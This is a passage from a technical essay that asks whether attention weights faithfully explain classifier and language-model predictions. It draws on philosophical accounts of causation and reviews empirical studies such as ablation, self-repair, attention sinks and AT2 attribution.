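On Woodward's account, one thing causes another if *some* intervention on the first changes the second, and moving the weight to "film" changes the prediction. (Woodward calls a relationship "invariant" if it continues to hold under intervention, which is unrelated to the invariance requirement.) So premise 2 of the critics' argument, that very different weights would have changed the prediction, is stricter than causation requires.

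This gives the defenders little support, though, because almost any review passes Woodward's test if it has two words that push the prediction differently. Passing shows that attention was a cause of the prediction, but not that the heat map means what people think it means. Woodward also holds that to explain an outcome is to explain why it occurred "rather than some alternative", and a heat map doesn't show which alternative is meant. Someone who sees the dark shading can correctly conclude that the classifier relied on an insult and not on "film", but would be wrong to conclude that it needed "dreadful" and could not have used "awful". People can easily make that mistake when they see a dark word beside a pale one.

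The choice of comparison also affects what the 2019 experiments show. An adversarial search finds one alternative that leaves the prediction unchanged, but most other alternatives could still change it a lot. Shuffling is better evidence, but Jain and Wallace recorded the median change, and a small median shows only that at least half of the shuffles had little effect. For "dreadful awful film", four of the six orderings leave the probability at 0.02 and two raise it to 0.40, so the median change is zero.

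In some models, the prediction is the same whichever attention patterns are compared. If the encoder has spread the verdict so evenly that every position pushes by −4, every attention pattern gives a prediction of 0.02. Tutek and Šnajder's ordinary news classifier came fairly close to this, since it could attend to almost any word and still make the same prediction. For an input where the predictions are this uniform, the attention pattern made no difference.

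### Causes that have a backup

The simple version of Lewis's test can give the wrong answer even when the comparison is clear. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down, but fire B would have done so soon afterwards. The house would have burned without fire A, so fire A fails the test, yet most people, and many juries, would still call it the cause.

Philosophers often use a smaller example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's equally well-aimed rock arrives, so the bottle would have shattered even without her throw. Halpern and Pearl answer that an effect may depend on its cause only under certain *contingencies*. Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that their earlier definition allowed us to consider a case in which Billy doesn't throw.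 *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) applies the modified definition, which is stricter because it lets us hold other facts fixed only as they actually were. The paper holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. The bottle then stays intact if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause.

The same test works for the review. "Awful" is a backup for "dreadful", and the inserted pattern leaves the prediction unchanged by raising the weight on "awful" from 0.05 to 0.9. Applying Halpern's idea means holding that weight at its actual value of 0.05. Since the weights must sum to one, any weight taken from "dreadful" then has to go to "film", and the probability rises to 0.40. The weight on "dreadful" therefore counts as a cause of the prediction, even though another pattern would have given the same result.

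Whether a throw counts as a cause depends on which variables the model includes. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that a model with only the two throws and the shattering can't distinguish Suzy's rock hitting first from both rocks hitting together. If both hit at once, it is reasonable to call both throws causes. To separate the cases, the model needs a variable that differs between them, such as whether Billy's rock hit.

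Attention weights are a variable of this kind, which is a point in their favour. The words and the prediction alone don't show which synonym in "dreadful awful film" caused the prediction, but the contributions to the sum do, because "dreadful" supplied −3.6 and "awful" only −0.2. With weights of 0.475 each, they would each have supplied −1.9, and both would be causes, as when both rocks hit. This partly answers Jain's complaint that a heat map may not show which of several valid causes the model used. The contributions identify the cause here only because the toy classifier reads each word separately, without mixing them as a BiLSTM does.

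### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

The demand for a unique explanation resembles the principle of explanatory exclusion, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim defended in 1989. According to this principle, one event can't have two complete explanations that are independent of each other. Kim was thinking of cases such as an arm movement that seems to be explained both by nerves and muscles and by what the person wanted.

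Two heat maps for one prediction are neither complete nor independent explanations of it. They are incomplete because the weights determine the prediction only together with the hidden vectors and the output layer, and they are not independent because both rely on the same vectors and layer. Kim's principle also allows an explanation by the attention weights alongside one by the scores that produced them, because the scores determine the weights. So a critic who fully accepts the principle still can't use it to argue that attention must be unique. The principle would be a problem only for someone who claimed that a heat map was the whole explanation, and that claim already fails because the map omits the vectors.

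### What makes an intervention surgical

All of this assumes that we can intervene on attention. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, deny it. They agree with Jain and Wallace's title but for a different reason, which they take from Woodward:

1. A causal explanation needs support from surgical interventions.
2. An intervention is surgical only if every variable except the target stays the same.
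3. Attention is the last part of a larger system, and its weights depend on everything the earlier layers do. Manipulating the weights therefore doesn't isolate them.
4. So nobody can establish a causal link between attention weights and the output, and causal explanations based on attention must fail.

They call explanations that only appear causal "causal fake news", and recommend that researchers look for non-causal ones. One of their examples is mathematical explanation, as when the layout of Königsberg's bridges explains why nobody can cross each of them exactly once in a single walk.

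The third step doesn't seem right. A program can run the encoder, store the hidden vectors, overwrite the attention weights, and then compute the sum and the prediction. The vectors stay the same because the model calculates them before the weights. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this a *hard intervention*, in which a constant replaces the mechanism that normally sets a variable. They add that only computing power limits our experiments on neural networks, whereas neuroscientists can't set the state of a brain at will.

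Researchers also do this routinely in transformers. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces the attention weights of chosen heads with equal weights on the current token and all earlier ones, and leaves the other heads in the layer unchanged.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "surgical". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Woodward's conditions for an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$:

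- The intervention alone determines $X$, and breaks the link between $X$ and its usual causes.
- It affects $Y$ only through $X$.
- Nothing that brings about the intervention also affects $Y$ by another route.
- Other causes of $Y$ keep their values, *except* those on the path from $X$ to $Y$.

Grimsley and colleagues' version omits the exception in the last condition. In their example network, $D$ influences $H$ only through other variables. They conclude that surgical intervention can't explain the relationship, because we can't hold those variables fixed and still change $H$. By that standard, flipping a switch couldn't explain why a light came on, since the current in the wire changes too. According to White and d'Avila Garcez, holding everything else fixed is part of Woodward's definition of a *direct* cause. The attention weights in these classifiers meet even that stricter test, because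 different weights can still change the prediction when the hidden vectors are fixed.

Setting the attention weights with a program satisfies all of Woodward's conditions if the new weights are random. An adversarial search doesn't quite satisfy the third, because the optimiser uses the hidden vectors to choose each pattern, and those vectors also affect the prediction directly. This isn't a problem for a single review, because the vectors stay the same when the weights change. But the search keeps only patterns that leave the prediction almost unchanged, so we can't use their small average effect to estimate how much attention usually matters.

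Grimsley and colleagues object that inserting weights doesn't isolate attention enough. They believe that Wiegreffe and Pinter had implicitly made the same argument, though Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is the opposite one. They object that inserting weights isolates attention too much, because it cuts the weights off from the scoring function that normally produces them. But cutting a variable off from its normal causes is what makes an intervention surgical in Woodward's sense.

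Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint is better understood as one about which interventions are worth considering. The Encyclopedia distinguishes "setting" interventions, which may give a variable any value, from interventions that must also be possible in some sense. It suggests that the best version of this requirement is only that the change can be coherently described and its result worked out, even if the change is physically impossible. Inserted attention weights easily meet this requirement, since the computer works out the result. An experimenter who wants to stay closer to the model's normal behaviour can insert values that the model computed for another input, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. For attention, these values would be a pattern from another text of the same length. The scoring function can produce such a pattern, though perhaps never for this text.

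Grimsley and colleagues are right on a narrower point, that the relationship between the input words and the weights lies outside the attention layer. Overwriting the weights while keeping the vectors fixed shows how the prediction depends on the weights, so any conclusion about the words needs a separate experiment on the words.

### Redundant causes and broken chains

Backups are also a problem for experiments on words or components. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers take Lewis's kind of test for granted and therefore make predictable mistakes. One arises from *overdetermination*, in which several causes are present and each alone would have produced the effect. If two neurons each drive a third almost to its maximum, switching off either one changes little, and a search that tests neurons one at a time will miss both.

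Erasing words one at a time has the same weakness. In the earlier review containing both "superb" and "wonderful", the classifier's confidence did not drop much unless both words were erased.

Mueller recommends testing combinations of components, although a large network has too many to try them all. He also recommends both removing a suspected cause where it was present and inserting it where it was absent. For attention, inserting the cause would mean starting with most of the weight on "film" and moving it to "dreadful". The probability falls from 0.40 to 0.02, which shows that this weight is enough to produce the verdict whether or not a backup exists.

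He concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one still has a measurable effect. Researchers have instead found *preemption*, where one component acts and a backup stays idle, as with Suzy and Billy.

The other mistake is to assume that causal dependence always passes along a chain. In a standard example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking. But the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

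Attention has cases like this. Suppose that writing "AWFUL" in capitals raises its score, so that most of the weight moves to it from "dreadful", but the word's push remains −4. The weights depend on the capitals and the prediction depends on the weights, yet the capitals make no difference to the prediction. So if a feature of the text changed the attention, we can't infer that it also affected the prediction. Under a condition Mueller cites, the inference would be safe if the middle variable lay on every path from the first to the last and the first could give it any of its values. Attention weights don't meet this condition, because words also affect the prediction through the hidden vectors that the weights multiply.

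Researchers who keep only the components that directly affect the output miss earlier components that act through them. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found a feature for "the next item in a sequence" in the third layer's attention, but had not explained what produced it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature as the target instead of the model's output, and found its sources in earlier layers, which detected individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

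### Later components that compensate

Jain and Wallace's classifiers have one attention layer followed by an output layer, so nothing downstream could step in when they changed the weights. Transformers have many later components that can respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much they do. They replaced one attention head's output with its output on an unrelated text, then compared two numbers. The head's *direct effect* is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. The other number is how much that logit actually changes when the whole model runs with the replacement:

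$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 directly but the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the later components have made up for 0.3.

They found such repair in several families of models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect was hardly correlated with the damage from removing them. On some tokens, the model did better with a head removed.

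Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models' self-repair was purposeful. They then found that possibly 30% of it comes from layer normalisation, which divides the running sum in the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and grow. This part of self-repair is a by-product of arithmetic and hardly a backup in the sense that Billy's rock is.

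Another part of the repair comes from neurons that were offsetting the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and the formula gives a repair of 0.7. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where the head mattered most.

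Some heads also act as real backups for others. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the book, heads called Name Movers copy "Mary" to the output. If researchers remove them, other heads partly take over. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of this repair to two later heads that normally suppress the copied name. It also reports that the Name Movers make some later heads attend more to the names and others less. A later head's heat map therefore depends partly on earlier heads, and it may show little weight on "Mary" only because another head has already copied the name.

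Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The theory of backups suggests that each description can be true of a different quantity. If we hold the later components at their actual values, as with Billy's missed throw, removing the head lowers the logit by its full direct effect, but if we let them respond, the logit may not change.

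Neither number is right in every case. For a Name Mover with an idle backup, holding the backup fixed gives a sensible answer. For the head that adds 1.0 and triggers a subtraction of 0.7, the same method gives 1.0, although the head's net contribution in normal operation is only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda also warn that replacing a head's output can put the model into states that no input would produce, so part of the response may be erratic behaviour with little bearing on normal runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter raise a similar worry about inserted weights.

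### Causal relevance and causal role

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to state such choices openly. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question. The lowest rung concerns association, the middle rung the average effect of an intervention, and the top rung what would have happened in a particular case. A heat map on its own is an observation, so it belongs on the lowest rung. The claim "This review would have got a different score with the attention weight elsewhere" belongs on the top rung, and it has a definite meaning only if we specify what stays fixed.

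Joshi and colleagues also separate sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness. An experiment may show that changing some set of components is enough to shift the output, but this doesn't show that the output needed those components or that no other set would have the same effect. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They call these potential gaps, since words such as "encodes" may be just a convention of the field.

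They consider claims about particular cases largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for attention weights in a fixed network. The program is a complete causal model, and anyone can rerun the same review with the same vectors and different attention weights. The harder questions are which comparison to make and whether the result holds for other reviews.

Even a successful intervention on a component doesn't establish what the component does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal *relevance* from its causal *role*. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the bird soon sings again. The sudden loss disturbs other circuits, so the immediate disruption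 doesn't show that the region itself produces the song. They cite Rushing and Nanda's results as a parallel because the measured effect there also depends partly on how the rest of the system responds.

They advise stating what operation a component is supposed to perform and then testing what follows. For "dreadful awful film", moving weight to "film" changes the prediction, so the attention pattern is causally relevant. Its role might be to single out "dreadful", or only to keep weight off words that carry no opinion. If it singled out "dreadful", moving the weight to "awful" should change the prediction, and it doesn't. This is evidence against that role in this classifier, but it doesn't show that attention does nothing.

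Attention might give little weight to neutral words, or it might give the most weight to the most negative word, in which case the two words here happened to be equally negative. To tell which, we could replace "awful" with a milder word such as "dull" in many reviews and see whether the model consistently shifts weight to the harsher word.

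## What tests on classifiers and language models have found

Under the input-sensitivity requirement, heavily weighted parts of the input must matter more to the prediction than lightly weighted ones. Recurrent classifiers meet this requirement only roughly. In language models, a raw heat map of attention weights often fails it or meets it for uninteresting reasons, but the weights of many heads together can predict the effect of removing part of the text quite well.

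### Removing what a classifier attends to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, trained classifiers to sort questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings. Some had one attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer to combine the words of each sentence and another to combine the sentences. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and left the encoder's output unchanged. This tests whether the weights rank the hidden vectors correctly. It is an easier test than the input-sensitivity requirement, which is about words.

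Removing the vector with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were close. But the two removals often had nearly the same effect even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the hierarchical models with a recurrent encoder, for 84 to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the predicted class, although these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer.

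Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time, highest attention weight first, until the predicted class changed. They compared this with removing vectors in random order, by gradient (how fast the model's confidence in its prediction rises with each attention weight), and by the product of weight and gradient. Ordering by weight often changed the prediction sooner than random order, but ordering by gradient did far better. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the weight order for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

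The toy classifier suggests why. The gradient of the weighted sum with respect to the weight $\alpha_t$ is the word's push, $p_t$. A word such as "film", with a lot of weight and no push, ranks high by weight and low by gradient, and removing it doesn't weaken a positive prediction. The gradient also has a built-in advantage because the test measures how quickly the predicted class changes, and Serrano and Smith calculate the gradient for that class, whereas attention weights aren't specific to a class.

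With a recurrent encoder and a single attention layer, the decision often didn't change until a large share of the vectors had been removed, even in texts of hundreds of words. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes only neighbouring words, the decision changed much sooner. With no encoder, it changed sooner still, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. So attention comes closest to meeting the requirement when each vector represents only its own word. Leaving out the encoder lowered the single-layer models' accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

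### Tasks with two texts

Most of these results come from classifiers that read one text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) compared single-text classification with language inference, question answering and translation, where the model must relate one text to another. They replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones, either in both training and testing or in testing only, and also shuffled the learned weights in testing. The table gives results for recurrent models with the attention that Bahdanau and his co-authors introduced. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for translation, which is measured in BLEU.

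| Task | Learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

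Vashishth and colleagues attribute the contrast between tasks with one text and tasks with two to the scoring function. In a review classifier, a position's score depends only on its own hidden vector, so they compare the weight to a gate, a learned factor that lets a vector through or holds it back. They conclude that such weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. In tasks with two texts, the score also depends on the other text, and they consider the weights interpretable.

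Neither half of this conclusion is quite right. We can still learn something about the classifier from a gate that lets "superb" through and holds back "the". The large losses on language inference follow from the model's design. Its final classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's vectors, so the second sentence can influence the answer only through the attention weights. With uniform weights, the model has no information about the second sentence, and its accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what it would get by guessing among three answers. The model needs its attention, but this doesn't show that the most heavily weighted words are the ones that matter.

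Uniform and shuffled weights are alternative attention patterns, so these results bear mainly on the invariance requirement. They show that on two-text tasks a typical alternative often changes the answer, though a search might still find one that doesn't. The comparison between removing the most heavily weighted vector and removing a random one is a better test of the input-sensitivity requirement. On single texts, the difference in effect was small even when the two vectors' weights were far apart, but on the other tasks it was substantial.

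The contrast between tasks may not apply to transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled attention weights across the layers of BERT, performance fell substantially on single texts too. Each attention score in BERT depends on two positions even when the input is a single text, so the comparison with a gate doesn't hold.

### Whether a heavily weighted word helped or hurt

The input-sensitivity requirement concerns only the size of an effect. In a review that praises the service but also mentions "horrible garbage", a classifier might put a lot of weight on both remarks. The heat map would then shade them alike, although they support opposite verdicts.

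Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this kind of shading misleads. For each example, they replaced the input that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell. They counted a violation if the explanation gave that input a positive score but the confidence rose. They tested nine explanation methods on six tasks, including questions about images. The table gives the share of examples with a violation for attention weights and three combinations of weights and gradients.

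| Score for each input | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × absolute value of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

In roughly three out of ten examples on the two text tasks, the model became more confident without its most heavily weighted word. Liu and colleagues think this happens largely because attention weights can't be negative. However, scores that use the absolute value of the gradient can't be negative either, and they have slightly fewer violations than scores that use only its sign. So the violations probably occur partly because the top weight often falls on an input that hardly matters, and replacing such an input can raise or lower the model's confidence.

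Some violations may also arise only because the remaining weights are rescaled after a deletion. If the toy classifier gave "superb", "funny" and "film" weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the sum would be 1.4 and the probability of "positive" 0.80. Deleting "film" and rescaling the other weights raises the sum to 3.5 and the probability to 0.97. This counts as a violation, but "film" is neutral and only took weight away from the two words of praise. It would be wrong to conclude that "film" was evidence against the verdict.

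### Why use attention when saliency methods exist?

Multiplying attention by a gradient is a partial move away from attention, and Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why researchers should use attention at all. They observe that in many papers in this debate, the goal is to find the words that mattered most, and the implied reader is a developer who needs a faithful explanation. Saliency methods, which score input words by their effect on the output, were designed for this purpose. They typically follow the whole calculation from the words to the prediction, while attention weights describe one step, after other layers may have mixed the words together. Critics also judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients, which raises the question of why researchers don't use the gradients directly.

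Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention to saliency methods. Bastings and Filippova point out that computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation used in training to adjust the parameters. They acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable, that those that erase words produce unfamiliar inputs, and that a list of scores for single words is a very limited explanation of a deep network. Neely and colleagues also found that the results of these methods disagree on transformers, so advice to use a saliency method leaves open which one to choose.

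These findings don't make attention a better way to explain predictions. Bastings and Filippova argue against using it to show developers which words mattered, and in 2020 their argument seemed right. They make exceptions for research into what attention does inside a model and for readers with different needs. In one experiment they cite, people completed a task faster with supervised attention, which is trained on examples of which words to weight, than with ordinary attention. The best answer to their argument came later, from a method for language models that learns how much to rely on each attention head. It outperformed a gradient method and took less time per explanation. It works partly because it doesn't assume that a large attention weight marks an important word.

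### Large weights on small vectors

A token with a large attention weight adds little to a head's output if its value vector is short, as with BERT's separator token. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the vector's length after the head's output matrix had transformed it.

Kobayashi and colleagues also ranked words from the most to the least common in BERT's training data. This rank correlated at 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words by giving them short vectors, and a heat map of the weights can't show this. In a translation model, the lengths of the weighted vectors also matched German words to their English translations more accurately than the weights did.

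In current language models, the most extreme case is the attention sink at the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token's keys and values are both short vectors. The token still gets a large weight because its key points in a similar direction to the queries. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), this pattern forms within two transformer blocks, even without the special marker that usually starts a text, and the vector at the first position becomes "semantically vacuous".

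Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attending to the first token is useful because it stops the model from mixing the tokens' information too much. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that a head's output can't be longer than the weighted sum of its value vectors' lengths, so a head that attends mainly to short vectors adds almost nothing.

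Suppose an attention head processes a first token followed by "film dazzles", and its transformed value vectors have two coordinates. The first token's vector is 5% as long as the average of the other two.

| Token | Weight | Transformed value vector | Length of contribution | Change in output if we remove the token and rescale the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | (0.2, 0) | 0.18 | 3.35 |
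| "film" | 0.04 | (0, 3) | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| "dazzles" | 0.06 | (4, 3) | 0.30 | 0.29 |

The heat map shows almost all the weight on the first token, but "dazzles" contributes more with a fifteenth of the weight. The head's output is (0.42, 0.30), which has length 0.52.

However, if we remove the first token and rescale the other weights, as in the last column, "film" and "dazzles" get 0.4 and 0.6, and the output grows to (2.4, 3.0), more than seven times its original length. By this measure, the first token is by far the most important, and all three effects are in the same order as the weights. The head passes the input-sensitivity test, but only because the first token scales down the output. That token's content still doesn't explain why the model chose its answer.

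The result of such a test also depends on how the experimenter removes the token. Deleting it from the text makes the next token the first, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* suggests that this token would probably take over its role, so the head's output might hardly change. Blocking attention to the first position forces the weight onto other tokens. The contribution lengths instead measure how much each token adds if the other weights stay the same.

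*BOS Summary* notes that models that read both images and text also put large weights on image patches with little information. A heat map can therefore still highlight these patches even when it leaves out the first token.

### Learning which heads to rely on

Researchers often average the attention weights of all heads to get one heat map from a language model. This average combines heads that look up relevant text with heads that act as volume controls. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, reads a report of an American football game and is asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. It correctly answers 21 yards, then lists the distances of his three field goals. One head attends to "27", "21" and "25" in the report. Two other heads attend to apparently unrelated words, and the average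 over all heads is highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

Their method, AT2, uses removal experiments to learn how far to rely on each head. It scores parts of the text, called sources, which can be single tokens or whole sentences. A source counts as influential if removing it makes the model less likely to produce the sentence that it did produce. The method works as follows:

1. For each head $h$, add up the attention to all tokens of source $s$, and average this over the tokens of the generated sentence. Call the result $a_h(s)$.
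2. Give the source the score $w(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$, where $\theta_h$ is a coefficient for that head.
3. To find the coefficients, remove each source with probability ½ and record how likely the original sentence still is. Do this 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the total score of the sources that remain correlates as closely as possible with the logit of the sentence's probability.

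After this training, the method can attribute a new sentence without removing anything. Suppose one head gives two passages attention of 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Their average attention is 0.3 and 0.4, which favours the second passage. But if the removal experiments yield coefficients of 2 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the weighted sums are 1.01 and 0.27, which strongly favour the first passage.

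AT2's removals match the input-sensitivity requirement better than Serrano and Smith's do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues block attention to a source in every layer and head, so later tokens can't get any information from it. This is almost the same as deleting the text, except that the remaining tokens keep their positions. When Serrano and Smith set a word's attention weight to zero in the last attention layer, the word's content could remain in its neighbours' vectors.

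Removing random combinations also helps with duplicate evidence. Suppose two passages contain the same fact, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with either passage and 0.1 with neither. Removing one passage at a time doesn't change the probability, so both look irrelevant. But if the second passage is present only half the time, the average probability is 0.9 with the first passage and 0.5 without it. The first passage therefore gets a credit of 0.4, and so does the second. Both count as influential, so we don't have to decide which one the model used.

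Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with three alternatives:

- the plain average of all attention weights
- the gradient of the sentence's log-probability with respect to each token
- a linear model fitted separately to each example, from 32 to 256 removals

The last is the most direct but takes the most computation, since the language model must run again after every removal. The tests measured how much the log-probability of the sentence falls without the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals.

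They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and questions about documents. A third model, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, so they could examine which parts of that reasoning its answer depended on. AT2 consistently beat both the plain average and the gradient, and it did about as well as the separately fitted models that used many removals. The plain average was quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini. Earlier work had found it good for some models and poor for others, so a developer can't assume it will work for a new one.

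AT2 performed similarly whether it learned its coefficients from the task at hand or from a general dataset, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. The heads with the largest coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini, but at all depths in the other two models.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the language model. After that, an attribution takes less than half the time of a single run and about an eighth of the time of the backward pass that a gradient needs. The separately fitted models each need at least 32 runs for similar quality, so AT2 needs fewer runs overall after about 2,000 attributions. AT2 is the best reply to Bastings and Filippova because it is both more accurate and faster than the gradient. They could fairly say that it has become a saliency method that uses attention as its input.

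Each HotpotQA question requires two passages from a set with many distractors. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores, the models answered better than with the full set. The gain was larger than from choosing passages by average attention or by separate models with 32 removals each.

These results are good evidence that attention weights contain information about which parts of a text mattered, and so can come close to meeting the input-sensitivity requirement when combined properly. They are not evidence about the invariance requirement, because AT2 does not test whether another attention pattern would have produced the same sentence. A developer can rely on AT2's scores without believing that the attention was unique.

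Cohen-Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge the limits of their faithfulness claim by restricting it to the effects of removing text. AT2 learns to match a correlation, so its scores indicate which removals matter more but not how far the logit will fall. To meet Madsen and colleagues' definition, the scores would have to be converted into predicted changes and the errors checked against a tolerance. A high coefficient for a head also doesn't prove that the model uses that head. Its attention weights could be useful for prediction because it reliably attends to relevant text, even if it passes on nothing that affects the answer.

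*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the approach to a model that reasons about images. It averages each head's attention over a region of the image and a stretch of the generated reasoning. With 32 layers of 36 heads, each pair of region and stretch has 1,152 averages, which are used to predict the effect of removing the region. The features come only from examples that the model answered correctly. This is worrying because people most need an explanation when the answer is wrong, and attention may not predict the effect of removal equally well in those cases.

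### Raising the attention to chosen words

Dangal and Shakya left the text alone and changed the attention. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens, help a language model to keep track of a sentence because other tokens attend to them. In every head and layer, they added a constant $\delta$ to the score of each function token before the softmax:

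$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + \delta b_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik} + \delta b_k}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the usual score and $b_j$ is 1 for a function token and 0 otherwise. The largest $\delta$ was 2.

At this setting, the average weight on a function token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the one-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2. The increases of 16% and 24% that the paper emphasises are relative to these small starting weights, not shares of all the attention.

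| Model | Effect of more attention to function tokens | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement | 10 |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, about zero overall | 5 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1B | No significant improvement | 2 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 3B | Up to 5.0 points worse | 2 |

This experiment bears on the invariance requirement because a systematic change to the attention made little consistent difference to the output, even though nobody had searched for a pattern that would preserve it. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than causing it.

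The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus. The average would rise by only 16 to 24% only if function tokens already held about four fifths of the attention. That seems unlikely in models whose first token takes so much of it, so the intervention may have been weaker in practice than in the formula. They also checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, and they admit that it may have disappeared at the longer distances where they report no benefit. They give the effects in points of "degradation", which they define as a fall in attention with distance, but their account of the method leaves out how they measured the change in behaviour.

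To support their conclusion, they also inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. At a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered GPT-2's probability for a target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for random words inserted at random places. They infer that function tokens help through what their hidden vectors contain, not through the attention they receive. But later tokens can use a comma's hidden vector only by attending to it. A more cautious reading is that the models already gave the existing function tokens enough attention, so more attention didn't help.

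Dangal and Shakya's last experiment tests whether attention predicts how well a model retrieves a fact. Each trial contains four similar sentences with invented names, and the model succeeds if it ranks the right name above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials, the smaller LLaMA in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. By their measurements, average attention falls between 5 and 80 tokens back by 82% in OPT, 90% in LLaMA and 92% in GPT-2, so the models that kept more attention on distant tokens also retrieved better. This contradicts their claim that the gap between OPT and LLaMA is the opposite of what attention would predict. Three models of different sizes can't establish a connection between attention and retrieval, but these results aren't evidence against one.

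The comparison within each model supports them better. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's success rate rose from 36% to 84%, even though its attention to tokens at that distance fell. But a longer distance also put more space between the facts, which could explain the rise by making them easier to tell apart.

Dangal and Shakya warn about systems that save memory by discarding stored tokens with little accumulated attention. These systems rely on the input-sensitivity requirement because they assume that such tokens are safe to remove. The warning is sensible, but raising the attention to function tokens doesn't test it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment comes closer, since removing low-scoring passages improved the answers, and learned coefficients chose those passages better than average attention did.
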